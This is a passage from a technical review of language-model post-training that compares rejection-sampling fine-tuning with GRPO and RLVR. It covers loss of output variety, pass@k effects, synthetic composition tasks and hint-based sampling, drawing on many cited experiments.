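However, fine-tuning on a teacher's traces does not always reduce pass@k. When Dang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on R1's solutions to a broad mix of questions, pass@16 and pass@32 on AIME 2024 rose more slowly after a while but did not fall. This agrees with the gains of S1.1-7B. The clearest falls in their study came from training small models for many passes over solutions to one kind of problem.

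Some loss of variety is desirable, because a base model's outputs differ partly by being wrong in different ways. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct outputs, 38% of the drop in variety remained on one set of programming tasks and 83% on a test of following instructions. Varied text also does not guarantee that a model can solve a wide range of problems. The models that Yue and colleagues tested had mostly gone straight from base model to RLVR, the route that preserved 93% of the variety in Olmo 3, yet their base models still solved more problems when given enough attempts.

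### Repeated passes and truncated sampling

In theory, training a model on its own unfiltered samples should not narrow it, since the average update is zero. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, investigated why this fails in practice. They had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 trivia questions, trained it on its unchecked answers, and repeated this for five rounds. Their standard loop departed from the theory in two common ways. It trained on each answer twice, and it used top-p sampling, which chooses each token from only the most probable ones that together make up 95% of the probability.

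Over four rounds, the entropy of the model's answers fell by 60%. Accuracy on a separate multiple-choice test fell only slightly, from 57.3% before training to 56.7% after five rounds. The table shows how much entropy remained after an average round as Sumit and colleagues removed each departure.

| Training | Sampling | Entropy kept per round (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Two passes | Top-p | 79.5 |
| Two passes | Full distribution | 85.6 |
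| Two passes over half the answers | Top-p | 88.1 |
| One pass | Top-p | 94.4 |
| One pass | Full distribution | 100.3 |

Most of the loss of variety comes from training on the same answers more than once. After the first pass, the model differs from the one that generated the answers, so the average update is no longer zero, and the second pass moves the model further towards the single answer it happened to sample for each question. Two passes over half the answers reduce entropy more than one pass over all of them, even though both take the same number of steps, so the effect is not due only to more training.

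Truncation causes the rest of the loss of variety, and the effect reinforces itself. When the top token has a probability of at least 95%, top-p sampling always picks it, so the training data in each round was less random than the model that generated it. The share of such tokens rose from 73% at the start to 90% after five rounds.

The flat result in the last row and the result for full sampling with two passes each come from a single run. The answers were at most 32 tokens long, far shorter than a worked solution. The experiment also didn't check whether they were correct, so it leaves out the push towards correct answers that defines RFT. It does show that a self-training loop can narrow a model for reasons unrelated to correctness. Collecting several solutions per problem can slow this narrowing. With full sampling, the model kept 90.2% of its entropy per round when it was trained on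 two sampled answers to each question, compared with 85.6% for one.

### How common solutions crowd out rare ones

A correctness check introduces a second cause. Suppose again that a model solves a problem by path A in 10% of its attempts and by path B in 1%, and that the two paths diverge at the first token. On average, a small training step on correct samples raises the score of each path's first token in proportion to how often the path occurs. A's score therefore rises ten times as fast as B's, and A becomes more than ten times as common as B. If the training set is large and fixed, later steps reverse this, because the model fits the set best when A is exactly ten times as common as B, as in an ideal round. But if each step uses fresh samples from the updated model, the next batch contains relatively more of A, and later steps don't restore the original ratio.

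Dang and colleagues prove that this loss of variety can be total in a simplified setting, where a model chooses among several equally good actions and one bad one. With small enough steps, models trained with REINFORCE or GRPO end up choosing a single good action every time. Even if the good actions start out equally common, chance puts one ahead and training then widens its lead. Their version of REINFORCE gives failures a weight of zero, so it is expert iteration in very small rounds. Adding a penalty on the KL divergence from the starting model prevents the collapse for REINFORCE. The good actions then keep their original proportions, but the model never becomes more varied than it was at the start.

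Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Biases in Post-Training*, model multi-step reasoning as a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. An easy path consists entirely of likely transitions, while a hard path contains at least one unlikely transition. Some problems can be solved only by a hard path. For example, comparing digits from left to right is enough to decide whether 3.9 is larger than 3.11, but not whether 0.8 + 3.1 is larger than 2.11 + 1.0, which takes a calculation. They prove that REINFORCE, PPO, GRPO without a KL penalty, and RAFT, which they treat as RFT, all eventually push the probability of every hard path arbitrarily close to zero.

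In a small simulation, the chain took a valid easy path in 21.7% of attempts before training and 95.2% after RAFT, while valid hard paths fell from 8.1% to 2.3%. RAFT also reduced valid easy paths from 20.0% to 2.3% on a second task that shared some of the states. On the first task, valid hard paths instead rose to 17.4% when training discarded samples that the chain already often produced, and to 16.3% under GRPO with a KL penalty. With either method, about a third of attempts were invalid, compared with 2.5% after RAFT.

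The theorem relies heavily on the assumption that the probability of a path in the chain depends only on the type of problem, not on the particular problem. The model therefore cannot learn that one comparison needs a calculation and another does not, and the best way to raise pass@1 is always to take the easy path, which is right more often. A language model's output depends on the whole problem, so it could learn to tell these cases apart, and Bu and colleagues warn against applying their results directly to large models. They also conclude that RAFT favors easy paths more strongly than REINFORCE does, but their formula for RAFT lets the samples change as the model changes during a step. In practice, RFT holds the samples fixed, so its first step on a batch is the same as REINFORCE's.

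### Successes only and failures only

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, compared the effects of learning from correct and incorrect solutions. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on its own correct solutions to MATH problems, with fresh samples for every batch, which is close to expert iteration in small rounds. They trained a second copy only to make its incorrect solutions less probable. They trained a third on both, giving correct solutions a tenth as much weight as incorrect ones.

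| Training | MATH, pass@1 (%) | MATH, pass@256 (%) | AIME 2025, pass@1 (%) | AIME 2025, pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Successes only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Failures only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both, successes at a tenth | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |

On MATH, the copy that learned from successes already scored below the untrained model at k = 4, and at k = 256 it was 5.7 points behind. The copy that learned from failures gained slightly more in pass@1 and lost nothing at large k. The AIME results show the same pattern but are weaker evidence, since one problem is worth 3.3 points. Entropy dropped quickly when the model learned from successes and stayed close to its original level when it learned from failures.

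The gap between the weights on success and failure is 1 for both copies, so their average steps should be the same over unlimited samples. With finite samples, the two copies differ in their noise. Once the model solves a problem in all eight attempts, training on failures makes no update on that problem. Training on successes keeps raising the probability of the eight solutions the model has just written, lowering that of every other solution, including correct ones. Zhu and colleagues likewise attribute part of the result to training on failures stopping once the errors stop. They add that when a wrong token loses probability, the alternatives gain in proportion to how likely they already were, so their relative probabilities stay the same.

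Zhu and colleagues got a starker result with Qwen3-4B, which can write long reasoning before it answers but was trained with that mode switched off. Training on failures raised its pass@1 on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it reaches with long reasoning, and GRPO did about as well. Training on successes brought no improvement and lowered pass@k on two of the three benchmarks. The model evidently already had a better way of solving the problems, but training it to imitate its usual correct answers reinforced the method it was already using.

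RFT can use the stopping rule of failure-only training by leaving out problems the model already solves every time. This resembles one of Bu and colleagues' remedies.

### Training on deliberately varied samples

A model can be trained on its own output without becoming narrower. The main example is DRY-SFT, a method from *Don't Repeat Yourself* (Fithian, Skobelev and Han, 2026). It changes only how the model produces its training data. For each problem, the model writes five solutions in sequence. From the second one on, the prompt includes all the earlier solutions and an instruction to use a different approach. The model is then fine-tuned on each solution paired with the problem alone, as if it had written that solution without seeing the others. The method does not check whether the solutions are correct.

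They tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct on three programming benchmarks with 200 attempts per problem. As a control, they trained the same model in the same way on five solutions it had written independently.

| Benchmark | pass@1, before and after (%) | pass@100, before and after (%) | Change in pass@100 for the control (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (short functions) | 75.7 → 73.5 | 85.1 → 96.0 | +0.7 |
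| MBPP+ (short functions) | 66.5 → 64.8 | 74.9 → 87.4 | +1.8 |
| DS-1000 (data science) | 35.7 → 29.3 | 50.7 → 63.2 | −3.4 |

The trained model solved 244 of the 600 problems that the base model failed on all 200 attempts, and missed 37 that the base model solved. Training lowered pass@1 by 2 points on the easier benchmarks and 6 on DS-1000, but the trained model was ahead from the second or third attempt on. When Fithian and colleagues trained on half of each benchmark and tested on the other half, pass@100 still rose by 7 to 17 points, so memorization does not explain the gain.

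In a further experiment, they discarded the programs that failed the tests and fine-tuned on the rest, which makes the method own-sample RFT with an unusual way of sampling. On problems held out from training, pass@100 was 7 to 20 points higher than the base model's. Filtering raised pass@1 by 1 to 2 points over the unfiltered version. Own-sample RFT therefore need not lower pass@k, though much depends on how varied the samples are to begin with.

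The 244 newly solved problems count as expansion under a threshold of 200 attempts. Some are probably due to chance, like the apparent gains of Xu and colleagues' untrained model. But chance cannot account for most of the effect, because pass@100 rose when measured over all problems, not just those the base model had missed, and it barely changed for the control.

The improvement is more naturally described as better use of existing ability. In the version without a check, the model received no information about which programs work, so training cannot have taught it what is correct and can only have changed which of its ideas it tries. The base model already produced varied programs when the prompt contained its earlier ones, and training made it do so by default. A model that fails to solve 15% of HumanEval+ problems in a hundred attempts at each probably repeats the same few approaches.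 Consistent with this, the average structural difference between two correct programs for the same problem, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.07 to 0.26 on that benchmark.

Fithian and colleagues leave open whether the alternatives are already present in the base model's weights or arise only as the model works through the sequence. To learn more, one could give the base model 200 attempts in sequence, with the earlier attempts in its context, and count how many of the 244 problems it solves.

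The method helps most when a model's correct programs vary little before training. Across nine models, this initial variety accounted for 65% of the differences in how much pass@100 changed, and models whose programs were already varied did not improve or got worse. All the tests involved programming, so it remains unknown whether the method works for mathematics.

### Damage that appears only after later training

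Training repeatedly on the same solutions can harm a model in ways that don't show up in pass@1 or pass@k at the time. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, Sheikh (2026) applied own-sample RFT to Qwen3.5-9B-Base in three ways, using the same number of training steps for each. The first model trained on 579 correct solutions about eight times each. The second trained on 4,480 solutions once each. The third trained on the same problems as the first, equally often, but with a different correct solution nearly every time. Sheikh then gave each model further training unrelated to mathematics and tested it on 221 MATH problems.

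| Training solutions | Accuracy after RFT (%) | After one pass of instruction training (%) | After a short, harsher stage of instruction training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7 | 94.5 | 95.6 |
| 579 solutions, about eight times each | 95.4 | 86.0 | 59.3 |
| 4,480 solutions, once each | 94.6 | 94.8 | 94.7 |
| New solutions to the same 579 problems | 94.6 | 95.0 | 94.9 |

Right after RFT, the three models scored about the same as each other and as the base model, which was already near the ceiling. Ordinary instruction training then lowered the first model's score by over 9 points but did not lower the others'. The harsher stage, with three times the learning rate (the size of each training step), lowered the first model's score by 36 points. Since the third model was trained on equally few problems and its score did not drop, the damage comes from repeating the same texts. Repetition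 also led to larger losses in two further sets of runs and with other models, but the size of the effect varied widely, with the extra loss under the harsher stage ranging from 13 to 61 points.

The first model still had the ability to reason after the harsher stage. Five training steps on a total of 160 new correct solutions recovered almost everything it had lost. Twenty steps on answers to everyday questions, which showed the format of reasoning but almost no mathematics, did the same. Mixing some of the original solutions into a gentler later stage, at 6% of each batch, prevented nearly all of the damage.

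Repetition made the first model more certain of its most likely tokens, but this alone does not seem to explain the fragility. Sheikh trained another model once on solutions sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which moved it about three quarters as far from the base model as the first, without repeating any text. This second model was robust to both the harsher instruction training and an even more damaging stage that rewarded bare answers. The model trained on repeated solutions was still robust after about three passes. Two passes were enough to reduce entropy in Sumit and colleagues' trivia loop, so a loss of variety can begin well before this kind of fragility does.

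All of these models were trained on tasks the base model could already do. To test how repetition affects learning a new skill, Sheikh trained models on program-written worked solutions for multiplying five-digit numbers in base 7, which the base model did correctly only 0.2% of the time within the token limit. Here repetition hurt performance during the training itself. The model trained many times on a few solutions scored 37.9% on new problems, while the one trained once on many solutions scored 66.3%.

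## Synthetic tasks where the model's prior knowledge is known

Researchers who test a model on a public benchmark don't know everything it saw in pre-training. If a base model fails a contest problem a thousand times and a fine-tuned version solves it, training may have taught the model something new, or it may have made the model more likely to reproduce a solution it had already read. Invented tasks reduce this doubt. Researchers make up rules that no web page contains, teach the model some of them, and test how far it can go beyond what it was taught. They can also generate new problems at any difficulty, and if the rules are strict enough, a program can check every step of a solution as well as the answer.

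### Composing invented string functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, wrote 25 functions that change a string of characters. One removes the vowels, another doubles every character, and a third alternates lower and upper case. Applying these three in order turns "htoek" into "htk", then "hhttkk", then "hHtTkK". The functions have uninformative names, such as func_16. A first stage of training taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to carry out each function when given only its name.

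The second stage trained the model on problems that nest two functions. The training problems used some of the 25 functions and the test problems used the others, so the model had already learned every function in the test but had not been trained to combine them. One copy was trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Another went through six rounds of RFT, each using samples from the latest model.

| Second-stage training | Accuracy, two functions (%) | Accuracy, three functions (%) |
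|---|---|---|
| RLVR on single functions | under 25 | near 0 |
| Iterated RFT on two-function problems | 15 | at most 2.6 |
| RLVR on two-function problems | 64 | 27 |

RLVR on pairs of functions also raised accuracy on four-function problems from about 1% to 15%. RFT barely improved after its first round, even on the kind of problems used in its training. Training on single functions was not enough for RLVR either. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training (2026)* found the same on tasks with data structures such as heaps and search trees. Models learned to combine skills when trained on combined tasks, but not when trained on the skills separately.

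On problems with one or two functions, the first-stage model's pass@k catches up with the RLVR-trained model's as k grows, as in Yue and colleagues' comparisons. On problems with three or more, the gap widens. With five functions, it grows from 4 points at pass@1 to about 25 points at pass@1024. Lucky guesses can't explain much of this because the answer is a whole string, so the result counts as expansion at a threshold of about a thousand attempts. Yuan, Chen and colleagues argue that benchmarks mixing easy and hard problems can hide such gains. The curves are evidence that RLVR can expand the solvable set on this task. They don't include the model that went through RFT on two-function problems, so we can't tell from them whether RFT expanded the set a little or not at all.

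The types of error changed too. Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro sorted the models' answers to three-function problems into categories. After the first stage, more than half of the answers ignored the nesting, for instance by applying one function and stopping, and over 35% misread how the functions fit together. RFT on two-function problems left this pattern almost unchanged. After RLVR on the same problems, no answer ignored the nesting, 28% were correct, and 55% handled the structure correctly but got a single function wrong. Part of this shift comes from the definitions, since an answer that ignores the nesting cannot count as a single-function error, but only RLVR eliminated the answers that ignored the nesting.

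It is less certain that composition was a new skill. The first stage consisted entirely of single-function problems, about 116,000 examples seen twice, and may have taught the model to stop after one function. Llama's earlier training also included a lot of code, which is full of nested calls, so RLVR may have restored an ability that the first stage had hidden. A result on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target (95 + 18 − 14 = 99), fits both explanations equally well. A model trained on two-number puzzles solved 17% of three-number ones. After RLVR on string problems that included two-function ones, with no further Countdown training, it solved 35%. RLVR changed something general enough to help with arithmetic, perhaps by teaching the model to work through every part before answering.

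### Rewriting rules with every step open to inspection

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pre-trained a small Transformer from scratch, so its training data was known. Their task uses 20 letters, each of which can expand into one of up to three fixed strings. For example, a can become qs, s can become iq, and q can become nd. Each string comes from only one letter, so the reverse move, a contraction, is unambiguous. The pre-training text consisted of long random chains of single expansions and contractions.

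In post-training, the model receives a string that was expanded from a single letter and has to reduce it back to that letter, writing down every move. For example, it can reduce ndiq to qiq, then qs, then a. The model gets a reward of 1 if the lines have the right format, follow on from each other and end in the right letter. The verifier does not check whether each move is legal, so a solution with an illegal move can pass, like a math solution with a flawed step and the right answer.

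A limit of 256 tokens makes the problems difficult. The shortest solution by single contractions just fits at difficulty 1 but is four moves too long at difficulty 5, so the model has to take shortcuts. It can contract two separate pieces in one line (ndiq to qs) or merge two successive contractions (qiq to a). Both shortcuts are legal, but neither occurs in the pre-training text.

With 1,024 attempts per problem, the pre-trained model solved 10 of the 16 problems at difficulty 1, 3 of 16 at difficulty 2, 1 of 16 at difficulty 3 and none of the 32 at difficulties 4 and 5. After GRPO, the model solved problems at both difficulty 4 and difficulty 5 within 16 attempts, although it had been trained only on difficulties 1 to 3. RFT improved faster than GRPO at first, especially on the easier problems, and then levelled off. GRPO kept improving, and its final lead was largest on the hardest problems.

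Early in GRPO training, successful solutions consisted mostly of single contractions. Merged contractions became more common from about iteration 5,000 and outnumbered single ones by about iteration 12,500. Parallel contractions followed later. By the end, most merged contractions were ones the model had already used at earlier checkpoints. RFT also found legal shortcuts of both kinds, but it found fewer and reused them less. A model that learns only from its own correct samples can therefore come to use moves that its pre-training text never contained more often, presumably because it occasionally makes them by accident.

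The result of zero out of 32 depends on the token limit. With a higher limit, single contractions would be enough, and the pre-trained model might solve some of these problems without further training. GRPO added shorter solutions. This is expansion under the stated conditions, but it is closer to finding a more efficient method than to solving problems the model could not have solved at any length.

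The shortcuts also depended on pre-training, and they never became common when contractions were rare in the pre-training text. Abdulsalam and colleagues then made contractions more frequent but scattered them, so that fewer directly followed one another. GRPO again produced few shortcuts, far fewer than when the same number of contractions appeared in longer runs. Pre-training on consecutive contractions apparently makes a model much more likely to merge them.

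### How RFT copies invalid steps

The two methods differed most in illegal moves. RFT produced many more of them, and they remained a large share of its shortcuts throughout training. Abdulsalam and colleagues attribute this to how each method treats a bad step inside a successful solution.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem, and two succeed. An illegal move occurs in one of the successes and in five of the six failures. A legal shortcut occurs in one success and one failure. RFT discards the failures and trains on the two successes, which contain each move once, so it imitates both. GRPO gives each success a weight of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. For the illegal move, the weights add up to 1.7 − 5 × 0.6, or about −1.2, and for the legal shortcut they add up to about +1.2. GRPO therefore makes the illegal move rarer and the shortcut more common. In general, with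 G attempts of which n succeed, the push on a step has the sign of

k⁺ / n − k⁻ / (G − n)

where k⁺ is the number of successes that contain the step and k⁻ is the number of failures that do. GRPO favors a step if it is more common in successes than in failures. It never has to identify which step caused a failure.

*RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* tested this idea earlier on ordinary math by planting steps that usually lead to wrong answers into solutions that still ended correctly. A model that went through RFT on these solutions did worse than the model that had produced them, and it often wrote more such steps itself. The paper's remedy was to sample many continuations from each point in a failed solution, find the step where it went wrong, and train against that step. Training on pairs of whole correct and whole wrong solutions brought no improvement.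 Failed attempts are therefore not automatically useful, although GRPO differs from training on a fixed set of pairs because it makes repeated comparisons with fresh samples.

The worked case also shows a limit of the explanation. The illegal move occurs in six of the eight attempts, but in only half of the successes. A model that fits the successes perfectly will therefore make the illegal move 50% of the time, down from 75%, and take the legal shortcut 50% of the time, up from 25%. So RFT moves both in the right direction too. Abdulsalam and colleagues prove more generally that, with unlimited samples and small steps, RFT and the policy gradient change the model in the same direction, which agrees with Davis and Recht's identity. The difference between the two methods has to come from small samples and many updates.

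Two features of the experiment could produce it. Once all four attempts at a problem succeed, GRPO makes no update, while RFT keeps imitating them, including any illegal moves they contain. The samples were also less random than the model's own distribution, because the experiment drew each token from the model's five most probable at a temperature of 0.8. Imitating such samples makes a model more certain of whatever it already tends to write, as in Sumit and colleagues' trivia loop. GRPO largely cancels this effect because its weights within a group add up to zero, which RFT's don't.

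RFT may therefore have levelled off because it copied illegal moves, because it lost variety, or both. Counting illegal moves cannot distinguish these explanations, since a model that levelled off for another reason might also keep making them. A direct test would be to rerun RFT and discard every solution that contains an illegal move, which a program can easily detect in this task. If RFT then kept pace with GRPO, the copied moves were the cause.

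The same mechanism may have affected the string task. One of the 25 functions drops the last character of odd-length strings and leaves even-length strings unchanged. If it is the outer function, a model that ignores it still gets the right answer about half the time. Those solutions pass the check, so RFT trains the model to skip a function. Yuan, Chen and colleagues did not measure how often this happened, but a model that skips functions in most of its answers would have had many opportunities to pass this way.

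### Boolean circuits in a pre-trained model

In the rewriting task, a shortcut is a fixed string of letters, so the model could memorise the strings that earned a reward. Abdulsalam and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with Qwen3-4B, in which the model simplifies circuits of logic gates. They replaced the names of the gates with meaningless tokens and taught the model by ordinary fine-tuning to remove one gate at a time. Then they applied GRPO with a limit of 128 tokens. The experiment only compares the model before and after GRPO, with no RFT run, so we can't tell from it which of the two methods does better.

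Before GRPO, the model solved 39 of 40 circuits that could be solved one gate at a time within the limit, but it rarely solved longer ones even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, with 16 attempts per circuit, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 in four groups of increasing length. A solution counted only if a program verified every step.

With GRPO, the model extended a kind of simplification it had practised to a closely related rule, but did not find an unrelated one. Training had required two shortcuts. One removes an exclusive-or of something with itself, which is always false, from a larger exclusive-or. The model used this shortcut correctly on all 20 test circuits with different variable names. It also applied a closely related rule, which training had never required, on 7 of 9 circuits. But it never used the absorption rule, which reduces "(X and Y) or X" to X, on any of the 11 circuits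 where that rule applied.

### Budgets and tuning

The string task did not compare DAPO and RFT on equal terms. DAPO ran for about 600 steps with 16 attempts at each of 16 problems per step, or roughly 150,000 attempts in total. RFT followed the same procedure as the first stage, which drew ten attempts at each of 50,000 problems. If the second stage used the same numbers, RFT had about half a million attempts per round and three million in total, so a shortage of samples is unlikely to explain its poor result. But DAPO sampled from an updated model at every step, while RFT did so only six times, and Yuan, Chen and colleagues report no search for good RFT settings.

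The rewriting experiment was better matched. Both methods used the same problems, four attempts per problem, the same batch size and optimizer, and the same penalty for drifting from the pre-trained model. RFT could still have been at a disadvantage if these settings suited GRPO but not RFT.

In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) deliberately tuned RFT more than GRPO, trying nine combinations of RFT settings for each set of training problems but only one published GRPO recipe. Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base on at most 100 problems. Each problem starts from a range of integers, filters and transforms them, and asks for a result such as their count, sum or median. On the easy and mixed sets, both methods had 19,200 attempts. The curated set contains the 73 mixed problems that the base model had solved in one to seven of eight attempts. The table gives accuracy on 300 new problems, on which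 the base model scored 67.3%.

| Training problems | RFT, one round (%) | RFT, three rounds (%) | GRPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9 | not run | 74.3 |
| Mixed | 69.6 | not run | 78.8 |
| Curated | 66.9 | 70.1 | 77.8 |

GRPO led RFT by 8 to 11 points, so poor tuning does not fully explain RFT's deficit. Running three rounds of RFT instead of one closed about 30% of the gap on the curated problems, a gain of 3.2 points. That gain is uncertain because testing the same model on a different machine could change its score by up to 2.3 points.

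RFT hardly changed accuracy at temperature 0, as the table shows. At temperature 1, it raised accuracy from 42.5% to between 51% and 54%. But a GRPO run that rewarded the model only for stating a final answer, right or wrong, reached 60.3%, so RFT's gain may have come entirely from better formatting.

RFT did not catch up with GRPO when it trained only on the curated problems, which were of medium difficulty, and it scored slightly lower than when it trained on the full mixed set. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT? (2026)*, a study of models that process images, proposed that reinforcement learning does better mainly because it ignores problems on which all attempts succeed or all fail, and so concentrates on those of medium difficulty. If that were the main reason for GRPO's advantage, training on the curated problems should have let RFT catch up.

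This version of RFT also had no limit on the number of solutions per problem. Only 595 of its 7,961 correct solutions to the mixed problems were for hard ones, where GRPO gained most. On the 100 hard test problems, GRPO with mixed training data raised accuracy from 29% to 58%, while none of the single-round RFT runs reached 30%. A cap like the one Singh and colleagues used might have narrowed the gap.

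This experiment shows that GRPO can beat RFT by a wide margin through sharpening alone. Within 64 attempts, the base model solved 98 of 100 test problems, which left almost no room for expansion, and the GRPO-trained models solved about 96. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization (2026)* likewise found that reinforcement learning on tasks that combine known parts mainly improved the first attempt and made little difference at larger k.

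### Why the gap is smaller on ordinary math

In Xiong and colleagues' experiments on ordinary math problems, a form of RFT achieved well over 80% of GRPO's gain. One reason is that their version sampled new solutions from the current model in every iteration, using a pool of hundreds of thousands of problems. Yuan, Chen and colleagues drew new samples six times, and Chaudhry at most three. Fresh samples can't fully explain the difference, because RFT in the rewriting task also learned from the current model's attempts and still levelled off.

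The length of training probably also matters. In Xiong and colleagues' runs, too, learning from correct solutions was faster at first, but GRPO later overtook it. The shortcuts in the rewriting task took thousands of iterations to become common. A comparison that stops early will favor RFT, or at least make the methods look alike.

How the model behaves before fine-tuning may matter most. An instruction-trained model already approaches most school and contest problems sensibly and needs to do so more reliably, so most of its solutions that pass the check are sound. As on hard math problems, a larger share of the passing solutions is flawed when the model rarely solves a problem properly, which may happen when it usually ignores half of the task. RFT may then reinforce the bad habit as much as the good one, and failed attempts become the main source of information about which habit is good.

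*RL in Name Only?* (2025) fits this account. It found that repeated supervised training on filtered samples, including both correct and wrong solutions, performed about as well as GRPO on GSM8K and Countdown. This result can't show that the wrong solutions were necessary, since correct ones alone may have been nearly enough on GSM8K.

### When composition has to come from earlier training

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) reached a different conclusion about composition. Their problems use arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 10, with results wrapping around after 10, and each problem assigns new symbols to the numbers. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on worked solutions and then applied GRPO. Like the circuit experiment, theirs did not include RFT.

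In one experiment, GRPO trained the model on chains of three to five small problems, each using the result of the one before. GRPO greatly improved accuracy on these chains if the worked solutions had included chains of two. It brought no improvement if they had included only separate problems, even though the model could solve those. Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that GRPO can extend composition but does not teach it from scratch, and they note that this conflicts with the string results.

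The two experiments may conflict less than they seem to. Yuan, Chen and colleagues started GRPO on two-function problems, which their model could sometimes solve already, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues started at three parts. If a model without any practice in chaining gets through each link 10% of the time, it succeeds in about 10% of attempts at a two-part chain, which has one link, and about one in 10,000 attempts at a five-part chain, which has four. With eight attempts per problem, GRPO would almost never produce a success on the longest chains and would have little to learn from. Running GRPO on two-part chains first would test this explanation. Llama is also a larger model and may have learned more about nesting from code. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite (2025)* found that a model that had learned to recall facts and to use facts from a text did not reliably combine the two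 until further training required it, which supports both groups on this point.

Another experiment by Krishnamurthy and colleagues shows how much selection alone can achieve. Some problems gave a starting number and asked for the result of several operations, while others gave the result and asked for the starting number. The worked solutions went through the operations either forwards or backwards. Forward solutions suit the first type of problem and backward solutions suit the second. GRPO raised accuracy on longer problems from 57.0% to 58.3% for a model that had seen only forward solutions, and from 47.0% to 95.7% for a model that had seen both kinds, assigned at random. Most of the larger gain came from learning which method suits which type of problem. GRPO never produced a method that was not in the worked solutions.

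RFT should be able to learn this kind of choice. Before GRPO, the forward-only model succeeded in 97% of its attempts on the longer problems of the first type, and the backward-only model in 12%. If a model with these success rates used each method half the time, about 89% of its correct solutions would use the forward method, and one ideal round of RFT would raise its use of that method to the same share. The correct samples here show which method to use, but in the string task they may often not have.

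## Getting correct samples on problems the model fails: hints, easier problems and search

A problem on which every attempt fails contributes nothing to RFT. To get training data on such problems, researchers have changed how they sample from the model. Some put extra information in the prompt and delete it before training. Others start with easier problems and raise the difficulty as the model improves. In formal mathematics, a search program has the model propose many proof steps, and a proof checker tests each one. The model being trained still writes the solutions, so all of this is own-sample RFT or close to it, but the solutions can contain steps the model would almost never write if given only the problem. What the model can learn then depends on what the prompt, the order of the problems or the checker adds.

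### Showing the model the answer

The simplest hint is the correct answer. When GPT-J failed a training problem, Zelikman and colleagues put the answer in the prompt and asked for a solution again. For example, one CommonsenseQA question asks where you put your grapes just before checking out. The hinted prompt marks "grocery cart" as correct, and the model has to explain why. If the new solution ended in the right answer, they added it to the training set without the hint, as if the model had found it alone.

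The verifier already knows the answer, so in principle a hint only makes sampling cheaper. Let q(s | x) be the probability that the model writes solution s to problem x, and let p be its pass rate. By Bayes' rule, the probability of s, given that the solution ends in the correct answer a, is

q(s | x, a) = q(s | x) / p if s ends in a, and 0 otherwise

An ideal round of RFT trains the model toward this distribution. A model that followed Bayes' rule exactly would sample from it in one hinted attempt. Without the hint, it would need 1/p attempts on average, which is 10,000 for a pass rate p of 0.0001.

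Given a prompt containing the answer, real models write a plausible continuation rather than following Bayes' rule. They can copy the answer at the end even if their steps don't lead there. The answer check then rejects very few solutions, which may be why Singh and colleagues got so many flawed ones from hints.

On CommonsenseQA, hints supplied solutions to 8.5% of the training questions and raised accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5%. On GSM8K, they supplied solutions to only 0.5% of the training problems (roughly 40 of 7,473), because GPT-J could rarely write a solution that reached the correct answer even with that answer in the prompt. GSM8K accuracy was 0.6 points higher with hints, but this difference is within the margin of error, and the run with hints also had ten more rounds.

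Hints had their clearest effect on addition. After one round with hints, accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32%, and the model learned to add numbers of several lengths at once instead of one length after another. When Zelikman and colleagues later added longer sums to the training set, the model also solved many nine- and ten-digit sums, which were not in its training data.

### Showing the model a definition

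A prompt can also contain information that the model could not otherwise have. Yuan, Chen and colleagues used RFT to teach Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the 25 invented string functions. They gave the model a function's Python code and an input string, had it work out the output, and kept the correct solutions. They then deleted the code from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on what remained, so that it had to predict the output from the function's name and the input alone.

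Before the first stage of training, the model could only have guessed what a name like func_16 meant. The code did not appear in any later stage, yet after reinforcement learning on single functions, the model gave the right output about 90% of the time. It therefore learned something new from its own correct samples, but that knowledge came from the code in the prompt. This is a form of context distillation, in which the teacher is the same model with a longer prompt.

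### New rules, and what they displace

Xu (2026), in *A Cost That Practice Accuracy Hides*, examined what else changes when a model learns this way. The experiment used MiniCPM5-2B, a reasoning model with 2 billion parameters, and two invented rules for a fictional battery. One rule makes the usable charge fall as the current rises:

usable charge = nominal charge × (1 − k × √(I / I_ref))

With a nominal charge of 15 ampere-hours, k = 1/6 and I_ref = 4 amperes, a current of 16 amperes leaves 10 usable ampere-hours. Fifteen minutes at that current uses 4 ampere-hours, or 40% of the usable charge. Under the usual rule that capacity is constant, it would use 27%.

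Xu put a sheet of the rules in the prompt and had the model write two solutions to each of 128 questions. A judge model accepted the solutions whose final answers matched a program's. Xu then removed the sheet and trained on the accepted solutions for six passes. In a second version, the prompt also included a worked solution to each question. The table shows accuracy on new questions with new numbers, asked without the rule sheet.

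| Question | Before training (%) | After training, sheet only (%) | After training, sheet and worked solution (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply a rule once, as in training | 0.0 | 87.5 | 87.5 |
| Work backwards to a constant in a rule | 2.1 | 62.5 | 47.9 |
| Apply a rule over two periods in a row | 2.1 | 58.3 | 23.6 |

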